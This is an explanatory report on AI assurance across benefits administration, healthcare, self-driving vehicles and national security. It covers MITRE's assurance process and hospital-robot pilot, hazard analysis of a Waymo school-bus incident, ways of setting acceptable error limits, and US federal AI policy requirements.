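# Assurance of AI in Healthcare, Transport, National Security and Public Benefits: Requirements, Simulated Testing and Trials with Human Operators

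## What assurance is and why AI makes it difficult

AI assurance is the work of discovering, assessing and managing the risks of an AI system throughout its life, so that people can justifiably rely on it. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) explains that the term comes from accountancy and later spread to cyber security and quality management. In practice, assurance provides the evidence somebody needs to decide whether a particular system may do a particular job.

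Nevada's employment department has faced one such decision. When people there appeal against a ruling on unemployment benefit, a referee hears the case over Zoom. Since September 2023 the state has worked with Google on a tool that compares the hearing transcript with earlier cases and with state and federal law, then recommends that the referee approve, deny or modify the claim, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). State officials told Gizmodo that the tool would in some cases cut the time needed to write a determination from several hours to five minutes. A referee still has to check each recommendation. The department had been considering the tool since summer 2024, but disappointing accuracy rates prolonged the rollout, according to an Associated Press story, Arab Times' *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical*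 (2026). An opinion column, The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster*, describes the $2.6 million tool as already in place.

An accuracy rate provides only a small part of the evidence needed to justify letting such a tool recommend a denial. Evaluators also need to know whether its errors are recommendations to deny eligible claimants or to pay ineligible ones, and whether they cluster among groups such as claimants with irregular work. They need to know how referees handle a plausible but mistaken draft when they spend five minutes on it rather than an afternoon, and how well referees did without the tool. Nevada's backlog dates from the height of the pandemic, and long waits for money also harm people, so the fair comparison is with an overstretched office.

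### The basic terms

The definition of assurance above follows *AI Assurance* (2024) by Robbins, Eris and colleagues at MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for government. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), from Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl, defines assurance as a compelling case that a system is trustworthy. The work MITRE describes must produce such a case, so the two definitions are compatible. Engineers usually set it out as an assurance case, a structured argument that links claims to evidence. Dstl adds that assurance is not a guarantee, and that an evaluator who has found no evidence against a system has probably not looked hard enough.

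A hazard is a state or event that can lead to harm, and a risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Robbins and colleagues considered both for a prototype hospital robot that finds a patient's room, measures vital signs with a camera and files the readings. Two hazards worried them most. The robot could mistake one patient for another, which would put the readings in the wrong record and might lead a clinician to treat the wrong person. It could also get lost, which they expected to happen often, though the harm is typically smaller, such as a late measurement or wasted time. They designed the software so that the robot would misidentify a patient only if several unlikely and independent failures coincided. They also added a second positioning system, in effect an indoor GPS, to guard against the robot getting lost.

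The risk that remains after such safeguards is the residual risk, which somebody has to accept or refuse. Safeguards also introduce faults. The robot's new components could fail in new ways, and a second pass through the process identified 58 risks.

Dstl points out that exposure also matters. A fault that affects one case in a thousand may not appear in a pilot of 200 appeals. SNAP, the US food-aid programme, serves roughly 36 million people, and at the same rate the fault would affect about 36,000 of them.

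Verification checks that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation checks that it serves its real purpose. Food aid shows the difference. Under a recent federal law, most states with a SNAP payment error rate of 6 per cent or more will eventually have to pay part of the benefits themselves. The national rate was 10.62 per cent in fiscal year 2025, so states have a reason to buy tools that cut errors. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* quotes Kevin Thompson, a finance executive, who warned that stricter checks could also save money by making benefits harder to get for people who qualify. A tool that did this could pass verification against the requirement "reduce payment errors" but fail validation, because the programme's purpose is to feed eligible people.

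Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a system flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. In a hypothetical example, a tool looks for ineligible claimants in a group of 1,000, of whom 100 are ineligible.

| | Tool recommends denial | Tool recommends approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not eligible | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Eligible | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

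Sensitivity (90 out of 100), specificity (810 out of 900) and overall accuracy are all 90 per cent, yet half of the 180 recommended denials are wrong. A system that approved everybody would also be 90 per cent accurate, so the accuracy rate alone is little help in deciding whether to trust a denial.

If the tool is used in an office where only 20 claimants in 1,000 are ineligible, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it recommends 116 denials, of which 98 are wrong. Which kind of error is worse depends on the use. In Dstl's medical example, telling a sick person that they are healthy may be the worse mistake, but needless treatment costs money and burdens the patient, so evaluators have to measure both kinds of error.

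### Four uses

In benefits administration, an AI system takes in an application, wage records or a hearing transcript and produces a flag or a draft decision, which a caseworker or referee acts on. An error usually harms an eligible person, who loses money for food or rent, though wrong approvals cost the public money. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes states spending millions of dollars on "untested AI systems" to scan food-aid applications. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) notes that a claimant can lose benefits she qualifies for just by reporting slightly different incomes on two aid applications.

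In intelligence analysis, the inputs are reports, intercepted messages and images, which are often incomplete and sometimes planted by an opponent. The output may be a summary, a translation, or a list of objects found in a picture. An analyst acts on it first, and then perhaps a commander who never sees the raw material. A false match can lead to an innocent person being suspected or fired on, and a missed sign can leave people open to attack. These systems are unusually hard to score because it may be years before anyone learns the right answer.

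In patient care, a system might take a scan, a tissue image or a set of vital signs and return a measurement, a warning or a suggested diagnosis. A clinician decides what to do with it. A missed disease or a needless treatment harms the patient, and a false alarm also takes staff away from other patients.

Self-driving cars and air traffic control tools differ in who acts. A self-driving car turns readings from cameras and other sensors into steering and braking, and without a safety driver it does so with no human check. A tool for air traffic controllers turns aircraft positions and flight plans into suggested instructions, which a controller can refuse. Errors in either can kill passengers, and errors by cars can also kill pedestrians who never chose to use the system. Dstl singles out bystanders for protection because they are less likely to benefit directly.

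### Why ordinary software testing falls short

Conventional benefits software might contain the rule that a claimant who earns above a weekly limit receives nothing. A tester can try earnings at the limit, a dollar below it and a dollar above it. If one answer is wrong, a programmer finds the faulty line of code and corrects it. Developers of such software break high-level aims down into precise rules, each with its own tests.

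A machine-learning system has no such line. Developers show it examples, and training adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs roughly match them. Dstl says the training data partly expresses the requirements, for example that pictures like these are cats or that the vehicle slows down near an obstacle. If the examples contain discrimination, the system may learn that too. The developers also have to choose how heavily training penalises each kind of mistake. They should penalise reading a stop sign as a 50-mile-an-hour limit far more than a harmless confusion, because training that treats all errors alike does nothing extra to prevent that one. When the system fails a test, it may be far from clear what to change.

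There are too many possible inputs to list. Even a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 dots can take 2^10,000 forms, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Most of those forms are noise, so Dstl distinguishes the inputs the software should expect in use from all those it can accept. Among the expected inputs, it identifies those that come from failed equipment, such as a broken camera, and those designed by an attacker. This helps testers choose which inputs to test, but it does not give them the correct outputs. A program can calculate the correct benefit under a fixed earnings rule, but people have to identify what is in a photograph of a street, which costs money, and they can disagree.

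Performance also varies with place and time. Dstl gives the example of a vehicle designed for American interstates, which may do badly on British country roads. The invented benefits tool above got much worse at the second office, although the tool itself hadn't changed. Over time, laws change, cameras age and applicants learn to fill in forms differently. Engineers use the term "drift" for changes in performance after release. Developers cause some drift themselves, because a new version of the model, or the same model on different hardware, can behave differently. Evidence about the old combination then applies only partly to the new one.

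Randomness also makes AI difficult to test. Systems built on large language models, which generate text, commonly pick each word at random from a weighted list, so the same transcript can yield an approval on one run and a denial on the next. If a tool gives the wrong answer on a certain appeal one time in ten, a tester who runs that appeal five times has a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of seeing no fault. Developers can turn most of the randomness off, although small numerical differences between computers may still alter an output. The variation is also unfair in itself, because two claimants with identical facts may get different recommendations.

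People change how they work when they use a system, and testing the software alone cannot detect this. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) argue in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that testing has concentrated on how the technology performs and neglected how it fits in with its operators. In Nevada, the referee is the safeguard. If the tool is usually right, she may stop reading transcripts closely, which would weaken the safeguard as the software improves. The tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong is called automation bias. Staff who have seen a few bad drafts may also make the opposite mistake and ignore good ones.

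Engineers can avoid part of the difficulty by surrounding a learned component with conventional software, as Dstl suggests. The software monitors the component and substitutes a safe default when something looks wrong, so safety depends less on the part that is hardest to test. This suits vehicles reasonably well because a car can often stop, though Dstl notes that a car stopped in the middle lane of a motorway is not safe. It suits benefits less well because a claim has no equivalent safe default, and the claimant goes without money while the claim is on hold.

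### The MITRE laboratory

Because these problems call for different kinds of test, some organisations have tried to bring the tests together in one place. MITRE (2024) opened its AI Assurance and Discovery Lab in McLean, Virginia, on 25 March 2024. Staff can rearrange the lab's space to imitate a particular workplace. The lab also has facilities for evaluating language models and for red teaming, in which a team attacks a system to find its weaknesses, and it runs experiments with operators. MITRE's (2024) slides from that August describe two instrumented rooms for watching people use AI in simulated missions. A web-based "test harness" used with the rooms records what happens on the user's screen, relates those events to behaviour the researchers are interested in, and automatically prompts the user with questions.

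The hospital robot was one of five early pilots. The others were a policy search tool, a system that recommends courses of action, a biometric system and a microscope that overlays AI results on a pathologist's view of tissue. The team wrote software that degraded the microscope's images as a real clinic might, with poor focus, uneven lighting, coloured fringes from the lens and dark edges. The system then had trouble identifying potentially cancerous cells, and MITRE suggested that the manufacturer refine it before clinical use. A separate look at identity checks like those at airports found that people could rely on the system too much or hardly use it when their expectations didn't match its reliability.

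These findings are useful but modest, and a test on clean images would miss findings like them. MITRE's *AI Assurance* page claims that the lab "sets the gold standard", but Robbins and colleagues call the pilots lightweight and rapid. For the robot, they ran tests offline, in simulation, on the machine and with human participants. They judged the risks adequately controlled but did not put the plans for monitoring and for managing later changes into practice.

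Since then the lab has mostly published methods. The 2024 paper sets out a four-step process for assuring a system. *Risk Discovery Protocol for AI Assurance (v1.0)* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) turns the first step into a structured interview, in which the people responsible for a system describe its purpose, its workflow and the points where humans interact with it. The interview ends with a ranked list of risks. MITRE released the protocol in April 2025 and a companion, *The AI Assurance Landscape (v1.0)* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues), in May. The companion merges more than 50 existing frameworks into 11 categories and 66 specific needs, because the field had no common vocabulary.

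MITRE also wanted other institutions to copy the lab, and its slides list a healthcare assurance lab at UMass, dated April 2024, as one that came from the blueprint. NIH (2026), the US government's medical research agency, reported that pilots with MITRE had found researchers still relying on home-made tools because they lacked standard tests and benchmarks. It recommended creating a shared assurance lab of its own.

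### The order of evidence

Evidence about a system tends to build up in a rough order, from work that endangers nobody to work that affects real people. The agency first writes requirements stating what the tool is for, where staff may use it and which errors they can tolerate. Without these, testers cannot judge whether a result is good or bad. Next, testers run the tool on recorded cases, such as old appeals or scans, and count its mistakes. This is comparatively cheap and exposes major faults, but old files include only situations that have already occurred, and some of the old decisions were wrong.

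Simulation supplies rare and dangerous events that the recorded cases lack, such as a child running out between parked cars, but the simulated world may not resemble the real one. Trials with people then test how referees, controllers or clinicians respond to the system's errors. Staged release follows, in a few offices or on a few streets. It often begins in shadow mode, where the system runs on live cases but its output doesn't affect them. Monitoring continues for as long as the system is in use. When it detects a change, such as a new benefit rule or a new version of the model, the developers have to go back to the recorded cases, and sometimes to the requirements.

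## Turning an intended use into testable requirements

An agency buying an AI system usually starts with a purpose, such as helping caseworkers read claim documents faster. Nobody can test a purpose directly, so someone first has to work out what could go wrong, for whom and under which conditions, and then decide how often to allow it. Robbins and colleagues at MITRE divide this work into four steps and collect the results in an assurance plan that stays with the system for as long as it is in use.

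### MITRE's four steps

| Step | What the team does | What it adds to the assurance plan |
|---|---|---|
| Discover needs | Studies the task, the proposed system, its users and its foreseeable misuse | A list of activities with resources, deadlines, responsible people and relevant policies; a description of the system and its use; the requirements |
| Characterise and prioritise risks | Estimates how severe and how likely each risk is, drawing on experts and early trials | A first risk assessment |
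| Evaluate risks | Tests the parts, the whole system, the system with its users, and the system in its real setting | Measurements that complete the risk assessment |
| Manage risks | Avoids, reduces, transfers or shares each risk, then evaluates the system again | Procedures for records, versions, changes, faults, monitoring and testing; an updated account of the residual risk |

Every requirement in the plan must be testable, and the harm and likelihood that make up each risk should be too. Early tests can be informal. A team might show caseworkers a paper mock-up to find risks the designers overlooked, and leave rigorous measurement until the product is mature enough to buy. Teams can also stop after any step. In MITRE's pilots, the report from the first step was useful by itself because it identified problems early.

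The process covers more than safety engineering normally does. The team lists wasting users' time as a risk, even if the system never hurts anyone, and ranks risks by their importance to the particular job. Engineers may know a language model's general faults, such as inventing text, without anyone having checked whether it can read a handwritten rent receipt. Some aims conflict, as MITRE's *The AI Assurance Landscape* (2025) acknowledges. For example, a document reader that sends every blurred payslip to a person will make few mistakes but save little time.

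The four steps do not determine how much risk is acceptable. Robbins and colleagues concede that the field lacks standards for judging how consequential a system is and matching the level of assurance to it. Jin and Kapusta (2025) have since proposed a framework for the US Defense Department that organises assurance around explicit claims, but a claim that a system is safe enough still requires a limit on acceptable risk.

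### The hospital robot

MITRE's hospital robot, which measures patients' vital signs, went through the process twice. Robbins and colleagues described the system and its requirements while they were building it. They counted acceptance by patients and clinicians as an assurance need, so they treated inefficient behaviour that annoyed people as a fault.

The team judged many of the risks unimportant and concentrated on the two hazards described earlier, misidentifying the patient and getting lost. Evaluation supported the team's first estimates of both, and they redesigned the robot. The new software was meant to prevent misidentification altogether, while the second positioning system limits the harm when the robot gets lost.

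The protection against mistaken identity works only if the checks fail independently. If three checks each miss a wrong patient one time in 100, and they fail independently, all three miss together one time in a million. But if all three rely on the bed number, they can all fail when two patients have swapped beds. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that there is no feasible way to prove that diverse systems fail independently, although engineers can sometimes justify modest confidence.

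The second pass produced the list of 58 risks and also covered the parts the team had just added. The team had planned for the ways faults could combine, so that failures of these parts would not cause harm. After testing, they were satisfied that the risks were adequately controlled, though they found components they could still improve. They also drafted a procedure for later changes, in which someone reviews the change, automatic tests run, and the team evaluates the robot again if necessary.

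Robbins and colleagues report no failure rates, so a hospital can't tell whether the robot would confuse two patients once in a thousand visits or once in a million, or which rate the team would have considered adequate. The pilot shows how to find risks and redesign around them, but it is much less help to a buyer deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Writing down the operating conditions

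A failure rate also means little without the conditions in which it holds. Vehicle engineers have the most developed way of recording these conditions. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) uses the definition from SAE, an engineering standards body, which describes the operational design domain as the conditions in which a driving system is "specifically designed to function". An international standard, ISO 34503, sorts these conditions into scenery (such as types of road), environment (such as weather) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). The standard also separates the conditions a vehicle can handle from those in which its operator wants to use it. If the operator wants to run cars at night and the developer has shown only that they work by day, comparing the two sets of conditions reveals the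 gap before anyone drives.

Each entry needs a value that a tester can reproduce. For example, "up to 2 millimetres of rain an hour" is better than "light rain", which is open to dispute. The same approach works for a benefits tool, whose list might include document language, document type, image sharpness and the edition of the benefit rules.

The team also has to specify what happens at the boundary. Under the ISO standard, a vehicle that reaches it must either hand over to a person who is ready to drive or carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which aims to bring the vehicle to a stable stop with as little danger as possible. Brettin and colleagues examine a case that the SAE standard does not directly address. A self-driving car arrives at roadworks it can't handle and calls a remote operator, but the connection fails while the operator is guiding it through. The driving system is then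 without an operator in a place it was not designed for. Braking in a straight line may not be safe either, as several members of the group found in an earlier simulation of an urban road with another vehicle following behind.

One proposal would allow remote operation only where the car can reach an adequate minimal risk condition by itself. The paper proposing this illustrates it with an example and has been submitted to a journal. Its practical advantage is that it replaces a requirement nobody can guarantee, that the mobile network never fails, with one that testers can check by cutting the connection at many points in the approved area and observing how the car stops.

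A person or a monitoring system must also detect when the AI system leaves its approved conditions, and this means of detection needs assurance too. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) suggest warning the operator when the system nears the boundary of those conditions, or designing it to work somewhat beyond that boundary. They add that the boundary can be hard to detect and that validating operating conditions remains an open research problem.

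### Finding unsafe control actions

Older methods of safety analysis mainly identify parts that could break. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) also identifies accidents that could happen when every part works as designed. The *STPA Handbook* gives the example of brake pedals that kept breaking in a flight simulator but not in the real aircraft. The simulator's software left out the slight downward pitch of the nose as an aircraft comes to a stop. Without that cue, pilots pressed the pedals harder and longer than necessary. The handbook recommends correcting the software rather than strengthening the pedals, which would treat only the symptom.

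An STPA team first lists the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. It then draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back. Next, it examines how each command could be unsafe. Finally, it works out why someone might give an unsafe command or why a safe one might not take effect.

According to the NTSB, the US accident investigator, a Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a message asking a remote agent in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. Another car passed the bus, and the agent answered "No". The robotaxi then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, but there was no crash. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) dates the incident to mid-January, the month after Waymo recalled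 its vehicles over at least 19 illegal passes reported by Texas officials.

The main loss in such a case is the death or injury of a child. One hazard is that the car passes a school bus whose stop arm is out, and another is that the car stands still in moving traffic. The handbook defines a hazard as a state of the whole system, so "the agent is distracted" is only a possible cause. The control structure has three levels: the agent, the driving system and the car. The agent answers the driving system's questions, and the driving system steers and brakes the car. Camera images and the driving system's questions go back up to the agent. The team can now examine how the answer "No" could be unsafe.

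| Type | Unsafe control action | Resulting constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The signals are off, but the agent gives no answer and the car blocks moving traffic | The agent must answer within a set time |
| Given when unsafe | The agent answers "No" while the stop arm is out | The agent must not answer "No" while the stop arm is out |
| Wrong time or order | The agent answers "No" correctly, but the arm swings out before the answer arrives | The car must not act on an answer older than a set number of seconds |
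| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Does not apply, because an answer has no duration | None |

If the remote person could also brake the car, the last row would matter, since she might release the brake too soon. According to the handbook, analysts should record these actions even when a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may also fail.

The team then considers what could lead the agent to answer "No" wrongly and the car to act on that answer. The agent may believe that the signals are off because the image is small, delayed or partly blocked. She may also see another driver pass the bus and assume that it is allowed. A car did pass in Austin, but that does not prove that it influenced the agent there. The driving system may also give her answer priority over its own cameras. To prevent this, the team adds a requirement that the car stay where it is whenever its own sensors detect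 an extended stop arm, whatever the agent answers. Testers can check this on a closed track by parking a bus with its arm out and sending the car a false "No". They should also drop the connection after a correct "Yes" to check that the car keeps waiting.

Analysts can easily leave such cases out. The German analysis *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) identifies remote operation as an important source of unsafe control actions in a highly automated vehicle, but deliberately leaves operators' mistakes out of its example.

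STPA also works outside transport. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) applies it to a robot used in breast screening. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study in which Jatho and colleagues analysed a prescription-monitoring system and a face recognition system used in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both. These cases are encouraging, but we can't tell from them how many hazards the analysts missed. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that even the best methods are imperfect and depend on the skill of the people using them.

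The handbook claims that its four types cover every possible unsafe control action, but they are broad, and analysts of AI systems benefit from more specific prompts. Engineers who use HAZOP, an older method, consider what would happen if each output were late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that for AI they may also have to consider an output that is biased, offensive or a lie. Larwood and colleagues check whether errors follow a pattern, whether the same input gets the same answer, and whether a small change in the input produces a large change in the output. They apply such questions to an invented tool that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers when an aircraft needs to land unexpectedly. The recommended order might keep changing or take too long to understand. A controller might then ignore good advice, or follow advice that she doesn't understand.

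STPA does not estimate probabilities. The handbook calls it a worst-case method, and several constraints in its aircraft example have "TBD" (to be determined) in place of a number of seconds or a level of braking. The analysis shows where a requirement needs a number, but the team has to find that number another way.

### Setting the acceptance level

The least demanding rule is that a system must do no worse than current practice. This makes sense for an overstretched benefits office, where rejecting an imperfect tool leaves people waiting for money. But many offices may not know their error rate, and the rule lets the new system keep any existing unfairness. It also allows a tool to shift errors from one group to another as long as the total stays the same. Current practice is a poor baseline for cars, since about 40,000 people die on American roads each year.

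An agency can instead require the system to do better than a competent human. This standard excludes drunk and distracted drivers from the comparison, and most people find it easy to understand. But someone still has to define "competent" and measure how competent people perform. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that after a software update in November, Waymo believed its cars handled school buses better than human drivers did. The wrong answer in Austin came about two months later. One incident does not refute the company's claim, especially since six vehicles passed that bus. But it shows that we can conclude little from the comparison, because a car can outperform the average driver around school buses and still pass one with its stop arm out.

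The public may also want far more than a modest improvement. The US rate is a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles, so a limit of one death per billion miles would make self-driving cars roughly ten times safer. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who considered a ratio of ten to one "nowhere near good enough". Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year, and he thought that even 320 caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby think it plausible that the target should be 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers. A target that strict would satisfy more of the public, but while regulators held back a car that was already ten times safer, people would die in crashes it could have prevented.

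Aviation uses a fixed failure rate. A failure that would stop an airliner from flying on and landing safely must be so unlikely that nobody expects it during the entire service of that type of aircraft. That service can amount to a billion flights averaging 90 minutes, so the permitted rate is about one failure in a billion flight hours. A fixed rate doesn't loosen when human performance gets worse, and everyone can see whether a measured result meets it.

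A very low failure rate is hard to prove. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that demonstrating the aviation figure by testing alone would take around 115,000 years of failure-free running. Aircraft makers also rely on a detailed understanding of how the system works, which developers of machine-learning components usually lack. If an agency copies the aviation figure into a contract for a neural network, the supplier therefore can't show that it has met the requirement. Testing can support a limit nearer one in a thousand, but only with carefully chosen cases. The agency must also justify the number and set separate limits for errors of different severity.

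British safety engineers often use a fourth rule, which is to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable. Under this rule, a developer that has met the permitted rate must still make any inexpensive improvement that remains. If a few days of programming would make a robotaxi reject a false "No" from its agent, the company should do the work even if its cars already outperform human drivers. The word "reasonably" weakens the rule, because the developer usually knows most about the costs and has a motive to exaggerate them, and because a tester can't score the result as a pass or a fail.

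The rule also needs an upper limit on risk, because the cheapest available safeguards may still leave too much danger. Bloomfield and Rushby would first show that the initial risk is tolerable and then use successful operation to lower the risk estimate. They accept Koopman's objection that the first users face more risk than later ones, but consider the approach ethical if the initial risk is low enough.

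An agency can combine these rules by measuring current practice, using the result to set a fixed limit, and expecting the developer to make affordable improvements even after the system meets that limit. This is probably the best arrangement for benefits and much of healthcare, where it is possible to measure the current error rate and test whether a system meets the limit. It works less well for cars, because deaths per mile are too rare for a short trial to estimate their rate reliably.

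### A requirement for a claims tool

Suppose an agency wants a tool that reads payslips, tenancy agreements and bank letters and recommends whether to approve a benefits claim. The main hazard is that the tool recommends denying an eligible person's claim. The agency requires that this happen to fewer than 1 per cent of eligible claimants.

The words "of eligible claimants" matter because a supplier could otherwise truthfully quote any of three error rates. In the earlier invented group of 1,000, the tool recommended denial for 90 of the 900 eligible people, which is 10 per cent of eligible claimants, 9 per cent of all claimants and 50 per cent of recommended denials. The new requirement allows fewer than nine such errors in the same group, which means a specificity above 99 per cent.

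An overall rate can hide a serious problem in a small group. If the tool wrongly recommends denial for 45 of 9,000 eligible English speakers and 40 of 1,000 eligible Vietnamese speakers, the combined rate is 0.85 per cent and the tool passes, even though the rate for Vietnamese speakers is 4 per cent. The agency therefore applies the limit to each language separately.

It also has to allow for luck. A tool with a true error rate of 2 per cent could easily get through 50 test claims without a mistake. The agency asks for 95 per cent confidence, which means that a tool whose true rate is 1 per cent or higher must have no more than a one in 20 chance of passing. Even with no errors, that takes about 300 eligible claims in each language. The finished requirement might read:

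> For claims within the approved operating conditions, the tool recommends denial for fewer than 1 per cent of eligible claimants, shown at 95 per cent confidence separately for each approved language.

Holding tools to a strict standard in every language also makes it harder for good ones to pass. If a sound tool has a 90 per cent chance of passing in any one language, its chance of passing in all ten is only about 35 per cent. Larger tests improve those odds. Where a language has too few claims to test, the agency can exclude it from the approved conditions and have caseworkers read documents in that language, provided those claimants don't wait longer as a result.

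Testers need to know reliably who was eligible. Some past decisions were wrong, so experienced reviewers should judge the full files without seeing the tool's recommendation. A tool could meet a limit on wrongful denial recommendations by recommending approval for everyone, so the agency also needs a limit on wrongful approvals. The tool could also avoid denials by repeatedly asking for more documents while people go without rent money, so there should be a limit on delays. Since caseworkers can correct the tool's mistakes or add their own, the agency needs a separate limit on errors in final decisions, besides any legal duties to explain a denial and hear an appeal.

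Whether a 1 per cent limit is acceptable depends partly on how often the office's caseworkers already make this mistake. If they wrongly deny 3 per cent of eligible people, a tool that meets the limit would cut wrongful denials by at least two-thirds. If they wrongly deny 0.3 per cent, a tool could meet the limit and still make about three times as many of these mistakes as they do. In a programme with 50,000 eligible claimants a year, a tool just under the limit would wrongly deny nearly 500 of them. A named official should have to accept that number before the tool goes into use.

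## What regulators and agencies demand

The country and the use determine whether an official may accept nearly 500 wrongful denials a year and whom she has to convince first. In some cases, the agency that wants the system also judges the evidence. In others, an outside regulator examines the system before release, or the manufacturer vouches for its own product and the regulator steps in if something goes wrong.

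| Regime | Who decides | Evidence required | Before or after release | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal civilian agencies | The agency itself | Tests, an impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, appeals | Both | Small pilots; waivers; uses where AI is not a "principal basis" for the decision |
| US medical devices | The Food and Drug Administration | Usually, equivalence to a device already on sale | Mostly before | Many low-risk devices; some software that advises clinicians |
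| US vehicles | The manufacturer, subject to recall by the federal regulator | Compliance with equipment and crash standards; crash reports | Mostly after | Limited numbers of vehicles that don't meet the standards |
| UK self-driving vehicles | The government | Proof that the vehicle drives itself safely and legally | Before, then monitoring | Separate permits for passenger pilots |
| UN vehicle rules | A national approval authority | Documents, an audit of the manufacturer, track and road tests | Before, then reporting | Provisional approval of new technology |
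| US autonomous weapons | Senior defence officials | Realistic tests; human judgement over the use of force | Before development and again before fielding | Some defensive systems; urgent military need |
| US intelligence agencies | Each agency | Broad ethical principles; detailed tests are mostly secret | Mostly not public | The civilian agencies' minimum practices do not apply |
| UK defence | The Ministry of Defence | Risk assessment and testing under a named senior officer | Both | Lighter treatment of low-risk uses |
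| EU high-risk AI | The developer or an independent body, depending on the product | Risk management, suitable data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy | Before, then monitoring | Military and national security uses; narrow or preparatory tasks |

### Agencies that judge their own systems

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, sets seven minimum practices for "high-impact" AI in US federal agencies. An AI use is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's rights, safety or access to government services. AI is presumed to be high-impact if it decides federal benefits, diagnoses patients, controls traffic or moves vehicles that could seriously injure people. An official who thinks one of these uses isn't high-impact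 must explain why in writing.

Before release, the agency must test the system in a way that reflects expected use and write an impact assessment. The assessment compares the system with the existing process, describes the data and the possible effects on people's rights, and includes comments from a reviewer who took no part in development. Someone then signs to accept the risk. During use, the agency must monitor performance, train operators, provide human oversight, offer affected people a human review and a chance to appeal, and collect feedback.

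Agencies often can't inspect a commercial model's code or data. They may instead send the model queries and study its answers, or give test data to the vendor and get the results back. The second method is weaker because a vendor that has seen the test can tune its product to pass.

The seven practices set no error limit. A tool that wrongly recommends denial for 5 per cent of eligible claimants could satisfy them all, provided the agency documents the rate and an official accepts it. The reviewer works for the same agency. The memorandum covers federal bodies, so it doesn't directly bind the Nevada department that runs the unemployment appeals tool, or the states that scan food-aid applications.

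A pilot is exempt from the practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies it. Vought gives no maximum size for a pilot. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable and, when possible, let people opt out. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice that would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", but must report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days.

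Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the practices or safely stop using the system. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed an unfinished monitoring plan and no completed independent review. Several departments had posted no update, including Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, and Transportation, which is responsible for air traffic control.

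Some agencies instead reclassified their systems as not high-impact. The Energy Department did this with two Microsoft Copilot assistants, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system. These decisions may well be right, but they also removed the duty to carry out the seven practices. FedScoop found hardly any waivers, perhaps because reclassifying a system is easier than defending an exception.

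A completed form is also weak evidence that anyone did the work it describes. The Treasury's inspector general for tax examined five high-impact uses that help the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) select its workload. According to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026), two had no documented impact assessment and four had no records of data-quality tests, although staff said they had checked the data. All five used a data warehouse whose web page advises staff not to use it in place of the source systems for operational decisions. Under the memorandum, agencies must stop noncompliant uses, but the IRS instead agreed to finish the missing assessments by November 2026, seven months after the deadline.

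Outsiders can check only some of the IRS's AI uses. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March report by Congress's audit office, counts 126 active uses there. Of these, 65 were either too sensitive for public reporting or exempt from it as research.

Whether a use of AI counts as high-impact depends largely on the words "principal basis". FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised that AI used to support the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact if an official independently reviews the applicant's record and bases the decision on that review. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* adds that if officials merely approve the output, the agency must treat the use as high-impact.

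This is a sensible distinction, but the same tool can fall on either side of it depending on how carefully a busy official reads. If a federal benefits office adopted OPM's reasoning, the rules would not apply to a tool if the referee studied the transcript, but they would if the referee signed the tool's draft after five minutes. The office would have to observe referees at work to know which they do. Yet once it has classified the tool as low-impact, it no longer has to do the monitoring that might show this.

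### Defence and intelligence

M-25-21 does not cover AI in national security systems. It also exempts intelligence agencies from the seven practices, though it encourages them to comply. A footnote refers agencies to separate policies, including the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons and the intelligence director's ethical principles.

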